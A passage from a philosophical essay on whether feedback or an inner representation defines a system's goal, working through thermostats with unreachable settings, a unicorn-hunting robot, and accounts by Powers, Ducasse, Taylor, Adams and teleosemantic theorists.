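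The reply gives up the main attraction of an operational definition, which was that nobody had to say what purpose is beyond the tests for it. Someone who treats the cat's behaviour as evidence has to say what it is evidence of, and so has to explain what makes the cat chase the mouse. Chemists used litmus long before they could explain acidity, but they eventually explained it by what acids release in water. For the cat, Lewis's repair suggests looking at whatever it would have to keep while it pounces, which is already there while it crouches at an empty hole.

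## Placing the goal inside the system

Perhaps the present state of the cat's brain determines its goal when it waits at an empty mousehole, rather than a mouse, past success or what the cat would do in other circumstances. Engineers build simple machines with this kind of inner state, so the proposal is easiest to examine in them.

### Powers's reference signal

Powers held that a control system contains a signal that sets the value at which the system keeps whatever it senses. He called this the reference signal and added that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

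*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains the idea with a car's cruise control. When the driver presses the "set" button at 65 miles per hour, the device stores a signal for that speed. Suppose the car then runs downhill and reaches 70. The speedometer supplies a signal for 70, a part called the comparator subtracts it from 65, and the result, −5, makes the throttle close slightly. Both signals are inside the car at that moment, so the device does not need the signals from the goal that Rosenblueth and colleagues required.

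Powers blamed a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* for misleading a generation of life scientists about the reference signal. Its arrow marked "input" enters the comparator from outside, and people who studied the senses naturally took it for a stimulus. According to Powers, it is the reference signal. Engineers draw it as an input because the user of a machine sets it with a dial or a button. What an organism senses enters the loop at the start of the feedback path.

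A human driver has no button that others can press to set his speed. A passenger can ask him to slow down, but he may speed up to annoy the passenger. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) likewise argues that an organism's reference signals are its own, and that other people can influence them only indirectly, for instance by depriving an animal of something it needs.

According to Powers, these signals come from a stack of control systems, in which higher systems set the references of lower ones. *Agency* (2025) describes a similar stack, running from reflexes up to a larger system called the Self. For example, a driver who wants to be home by six aims at a certain speed, which determines how far he aims to press the pedal. This doesn't explain the reference at the top of the stack, where no higher system can set it, but a loop works the same way wherever its reference comes from.

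Powers (1993), in *Terminology of purposive behavior*, thought that words such as "goal", "desire", "want" and "intention" all relate to a single concept. In his view, this concept had no name of its own until control theory called it the reference signal.

### Two settings that nobody can reach

Suppose a thermostat's sensor produces 0.01 volts for each degree Celsius, and its dial produces a voltage on the same scale. The thermostat subtracts the sensor's voltage from the dial's and turns on a heater if the result is positive.

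A tenant sets the dial to 40°C when it is 10°C outside, but her heater, like the one in the shed, is too weak. It can keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than outside, so the room stays at 30°C and the error is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 volts.

If she had set the dial to 50°C, the room would also have stopped at 30°C. The difference between the two settings would show on a warmer day. At 25°C outside, the heater could bring the room to 45°C, so a thermostat set to 40°C would turn it off at 40°C, while one set to 50°C would leave it on. The room never reaches 40°C on the cold day, but that state is possible, and you can find out that it is the goal by waiting for a warmer day.

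Suppose two thermostats of the same kind each control a cooler, which runs when the error is negative. One is set to −300°C and the other to −400°C, the impossible target temperatures of the two laboratory freezers.

| Dial | Dial voltage | Room | Sensor voltage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40°C, heater | 0.40 | 30°C | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| −300°C, cooler | −3.00 | 20°C | 0.20 | −3.20 |
| −400°C, cooler | −4.00 | 20°C | 0.20 | −4.20 |

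Both coolers run without stopping. They would behave the same in any weather, so we cannot use counterfactuals about the room's temperature to determine which setting a cooler has.

An engineer can still distinguish the two coolers by replacing each sensor with a battery that supplies −3.50 volts. The cooler set to −300°C switches off, as if the room had become too cold, and the one set to −400°C keeps running. Powers's proposal therefore works where counterfactuals about the room fail, because it puts the difference in a part of the machine that someone can examine.

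The battery experiment also raises a doubt about whether the cooler has an impossible goal. Yin calls a thermostat's set temperature "a representation of a future state", but a room can't be at −300°C in any possible future. The comparator could easily receive −3 volts, so the cooler's goal might be to receive that voltage instead.

### Where the scale runs out

The best reason to say that the dial stands for −300°C is that it belongs to an instrument with a scale. When the dial is set to 20°C or 40°C, its position corresponds to the temperature at which the error would be zero. The position marked −300°C gets its meaning from these settings, because the scale continues in the same direction at 0.01 volts per degree.

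Even this depends partly on a choice we make. A more complicated rule could agree with the simple one at every possible temperature but give −3 volts a different meaning. No measurement of a real temperature could show which rule the thermostat follows. We extend the scale in a straight line because that is simplest.

You can define a unicorn by combining ideas, as with the Fountain of Youth, but not by extending a scale, because a unicorn isn't an extreme amount of anything that horses have. A robot searching for one could wander through a forest with a camera, testing whether each animal it meets is shaped like a horse and has a single horn on its forehead. It would stop when an animal met both conditions.

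This robot could search for years even though there are no unicorns to find. Engineers can test its horse detector and its horn detector separately, since horses and horns both exist, and the robot never needs a signal from a unicorn.

But if a farmer ties a wooden horn to a horse, the robot will stop in front of the horse. If the robot was looking for a unicorn, it ended its search without finding one. It would also walk past a real unicorn that had lost its horn.

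It may well be right to reply that this robot was only ever looking for whatever passes its test, and so has found it. But that reply is clearly wrong about a person, who would touch the horn, notice the string and go on looking. European apothecaries once sold narwhal tusks as unicorn horn, and although the tusks passed the customers' tests, the customers wanted horn from a unicorn.

An engineer could have the robot pull at the horn as a check, but the farmer could then glue the horn on. Every further check makes the robot harder to fool, and if later checks can overrule earlier ones, it begins to behave like the person with the string. But something could pass every check, however many there are, without being a unicorn. To call it a mistake when the robot accepts such a thing, we need a way to say what the robot is looking for other than listing its checks.

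### Taylor's beliefs and desires

In his rejoinder to Rosenblueth and Wiener, Taylor instead explained purpose by belief and desire. On this view, the unicorn hunter's goal is to find what she desires, which is a unicorn, so finding a horse with a wooden horn would not achieve it.

Taylor acknowledged that an older article had suggested his analysis to him. In that article, the philosopher C. J. Ducasse, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), required three things for an act to be purposive:

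- The agent believes in some law, for example that if X occurs, Y occurs.
- The agent desires that Y shall occur.
- This belief and this desire jointly cause the agent to do X.

A prospector who digs for gold meets all three conditions, because he believes that digging will probably turn up gold and he wants some. Ducasse thought that a squirrel storing nuts does not meet them, because he supposed nobody would claim that the squirrel believes the nuts will save it from starving next winter, or that it has any desire about next winter.

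Ducasse also considered the float valve in a water tank, and called its action automatic but purely mechanical. He argued that we call the restored water level an "end" only because we have an interest in it ourselves. So he had denied that a standard example of negative feedback was purposive seventeen years before the 1943 paper defined teleology by feedback.

The belief-and-desire account deals well with missing goals. An astronomer can desire to find Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, and someone in a lift can believe that a disconnected button closes the doors. The account also explains how Oedipus could desire to marry Jocasta without desiring to marry his mother, though Jocasta was his mother.

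The account also requires nothing beyond physics. Ducasse said it makes no essential difference whether we describe belief and desire in terms of consciousness or neurons. If they are particular neural mechanisms, an act is purposive when those mechanisms are involved, and mechanism and teleology are compatible. A desire could therefore be a present inner state, as Powers wanted.

But an act can have the right causes and still not be purposive. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his grip loosens. All three of Ducasse's conditions seem to hold, but the climber has not dropped the other man on purpose.

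The missing element is probably the climber's guidance of his hand. If he were letting go deliberately and the rope caught on his glove, he would shake it free. In doing so he would be correcting an error, so the belief-and-desire account may need something like feedback after all to explain what acting on a desire is, though not to explain what the desire is for.

The other difficulty is that the account takes desires for granted. It explains why a state of someone's brain is directed at unicorns by saying that the state is a desire for unicorns. Jonathan Bennett argued that we need a theory of what behaviour must be like before we can reasonably interpret it as showing beliefs and desires, and he placed that theory within a broader theory of goals. Anyone who accepts both Bennett's theory and Taylor's definition will explain goals by desires and desires by goals.

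Taylor could take desires as basic, arguing that we know them in ourselves. That is consistent, but it doesn't explain purpose to someone who doesn't already understand desire. In his 1976 book, Woodfield suggested that describing simple machines as having inner representations is a metaphor or analogy taken from minds. On that view, a thermostat has only figuratively what the prospector has.

### Adams and Faber on represented goals

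Fred Adams (1979) and Faber (1986) wanted a kind of inner goal that simple machines could literally have. They proposed that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal-state. In Adams's version, the feedback process uses this representation and needs no signals from the target. His example was the position of a thermostat's dial, which represents a temperature even if the room never reaches it.

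Adams needs the dial's position to function within the thermostat as a representation of a temperature, whether or not anyone is looking at it. It isn't enough that people can read the dial, because the thermostat would control the room just as well with all the numbers scraped off.

Ehring objected in 1984 that this strategy leads to circularity. The car going downhill shows how this might happen. Its cruise control contains two signals, one for 65 miles per hour and one for 70. Both represent speeds, so the definition has to specify which one represents the goal. It can't identify the goal as the speed the device is trying to reach, because that is the idea it was supposed to define.

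This particular circle can be avoided, because the loop changes one signal and leaves the other alone. Closing the throttle brings the speedometer reading down from 70 to 65, but nothing in the device raises the stored number from 65 to 70. If an instrument instead adjusted its stored number to match the speedometer, that number would be a record of the car's speed and not a goal. This distinguishes goals from records without using purposive words, and it applies to animals too.

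Nissen raised a different objection in 1997, that negative feedback arguably means, by definition, adjusting to input from a target, so a system can't have it if there is no target. This is the old requirement that signals come from the goal, which a thermostat doesn't meet either. Nissen's objection is stronger against the robot in the forest, which, like the astronomers looking for Vulcan, gets no sign of how far it still has to go.

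Tugby thinks the obvious problem is that it is hard to see how something as simple as a thermostat could literally represent anything. Representations can be directed at things that don't exist, and Brentano considered this kind of directedness the mark of the mind.

George Molnar denied in 2003 that only minds can be directed at something that may not exist. He treated every physical power as directed at its effect, even if that effect never occurs. On this view, the thermostat's setting could be directed at 40°C, but an electron's charge would be directed at something too. If every physical power represents something, representation can't explain what is special about the thermostat.

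It seems better to accept that a dial position represents something in a modest sense, and to ask how much it can represent. The position affects what the thermostat does in a definite way, the feedback loop doesn't change it, and it normally corresponds to a temperature. These facts distinguish the thermostat from an electron, and perhaps from the ball in the bowl, but they don't yet show that the setting is about the room.

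### Is the setting about the room?

When a heater switches off at 20°C, the room, the air beside the sensor and the sensor itself are all at 20°C, and the sensor's voltage is 0.20. The dial setting matches all four. If someone puts a reading lamp next to the sensor, the sensor warms to 20°C and the heating goes off while the rest of the room cools to 14°C. The thermostat still keeps the sensor's reading at the dial setting, even though the room is cold.

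If systems control what they sense, as Powers held, then a thermostat's setting specifies what its sensor should read. This makes the theory exact, but it implies that the thermostat made no mistake about the lamp. By the same reasoning, a unicorn hunter's goal would be to have certain experiences, and a sufficiently vivid dream would satisfy her, which most people who look for unicorns would deny.

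Adding sensors makes it more reasonable to say that the setting is about the room. Suppose the thermostat has five sensors in different places and uses the middle reading. A lamp beside one sensor will now make little difference. The thermostat still receives only voltages, but it no longer holds any particular one steady, and the room's temperature is what the five normally have in common. Someone who checks a horn by touch as well as by sight is in a similar position. But five lamps would fool the thermostat, and it would still be unclear why that should count as being fooled.

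Many philosophers answer that it depends on what the sensor is for. Its function is to track the temperature of the room, so it fails at that function when the lamp is on. Teleosemantic theories use biological function to explain what inner states are about. For example, frogs snap at small dark moving things, including pellets that experimenters flick past them. The frogs' ancestors survived partly because such things were often insects, so under these theories snapping at a pellet is a mistake.

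The word "function" may bring purpose back into the definition, depending on what a function is. If a part's function is its contribution to a goal, as Nagel thought, the explanation is circular. The system has a goal because it has a representation, it has a representation because one of its parts has a function, and the part has a function because it contributes to a goal.

A historical account avoids the circle by defining a part's function as the effect for which natural selection preserved it, since one can describe natural selection without mentioning purposes. But on this account, a frog that formed by chance would have no goals, no matter how closely it resembled other frogs, just as the log at the sluice gate had none on the historical reading of Wright's formula.

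The historical account is also least useful for the machines that the feedback definition started from. Natural selection did not preserve thermostats. Their sensors have the function of tracking room temperature because engineers intended them to, so explaining that function already assumes a purpose, namely the engineers' intention.

Barandiaran and Rama also connect goal-directedness with teleosemantics, but they do so through the living organism's present organisation. Basing functions on self-maintenance avoids the problems raised by the chance frog and the engineer, but the hunger striker, whose goal works against self-maintenance, is again a counterexample.

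Selection leaves some questions open too. The frogs' ancestors fed by catching small dark moving things, most of which were insects, so it isn't obvious whether the frog's inner state is about insects or about small dark moving things. Unicorns never existed and so played no part in selection, which means the content of a search for one would have to be built from simpler contents, like the robot's horse and horn.

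*Representational Content in Humans and Machines* treats the question of how any system's states can be about something as a problem for people as much as for machines. It attributes the problem to a framework that has dominated thought about the mind since at least Aristotle. If that is right, the thermostat's critics must explain how the unicorn hunter represents things, not just say that she does and the thermostat doesn't.

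### Does feedback still do the defining?

An engineer can test the repaired theory on a thermostat by finding the comparator, measuring the two voltages and replacing the sensor with a battery. So the theory is still operational for thermostats, but it is no longer behaviouristic in the 1943 sense, because she has to look inside. Looking inside is a fair reply to the complaint about behaviourist assumptions that Wimsatt found in Taylor and Scheffler, and it lets her distinguish the cooler set to −300°C from the one set to −400°C.

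Reference signals are harder to inspect in living things. Powers accepted that they can't be accessed from outside, and that we observe them only indirectly, as the states in which an organism prefers to keep its inputs. His test for the controlled variable can identify such a state only if the organism can reach it. To identify an unreachable goal, someone would have to find the signal in the nervous system.

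Nobody knows what measurement would show whether the unicorn hunter's brain state is about unicorns or about horses with horns. Asking her is worthwhile, but her answer helps only if you know what her words are about. The repaired theory is therefore operational for goals on a scale that an experimenter can calibrate, but not yet for most of the goals people talk about.

*Emotion Regulation* (2019) argues, to the contrary, that negative feedback is sufficient for regulation, without a representation of a goal. Its examples are satiety and habituation. Eating makes you full, which makes you eat less, and a repeated noise startles you less and less. Neither process seems to be driven by a representation of how full or how calm to be.

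An old experiment that Yin describes supports this view. Physiologists cut a frog's spinal cord and put acid on its skin, and the frog wiped the spot. Yin treats this as a control system whose reference signal for acid is close to zero. If the reference is exactly zero, any signal from the acid is already the error, and the frog needs no separate inner state that stands for clean skin. Calling the absence of a signal a "representation" of the goal would add nothing to the description of the loop.

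For simple regulation, feedback can account for almost all of the purpose, and an inner goal may be no more than the value at which correction stops. In the search for Vulcan, by contrast, an inner state defines the purpose and feedback helps to carry it out. An astronomer uses feedback to keep his telescope steady and point it where he intends. If he lost that control, he would search badly, but he would still be looking for Vulcan. If he kept it but lost whatever inner state is about Vulcan, he would just be moving a telescope. The feedback definition can therefore cover his search only if we add a separate account of what that state is about.
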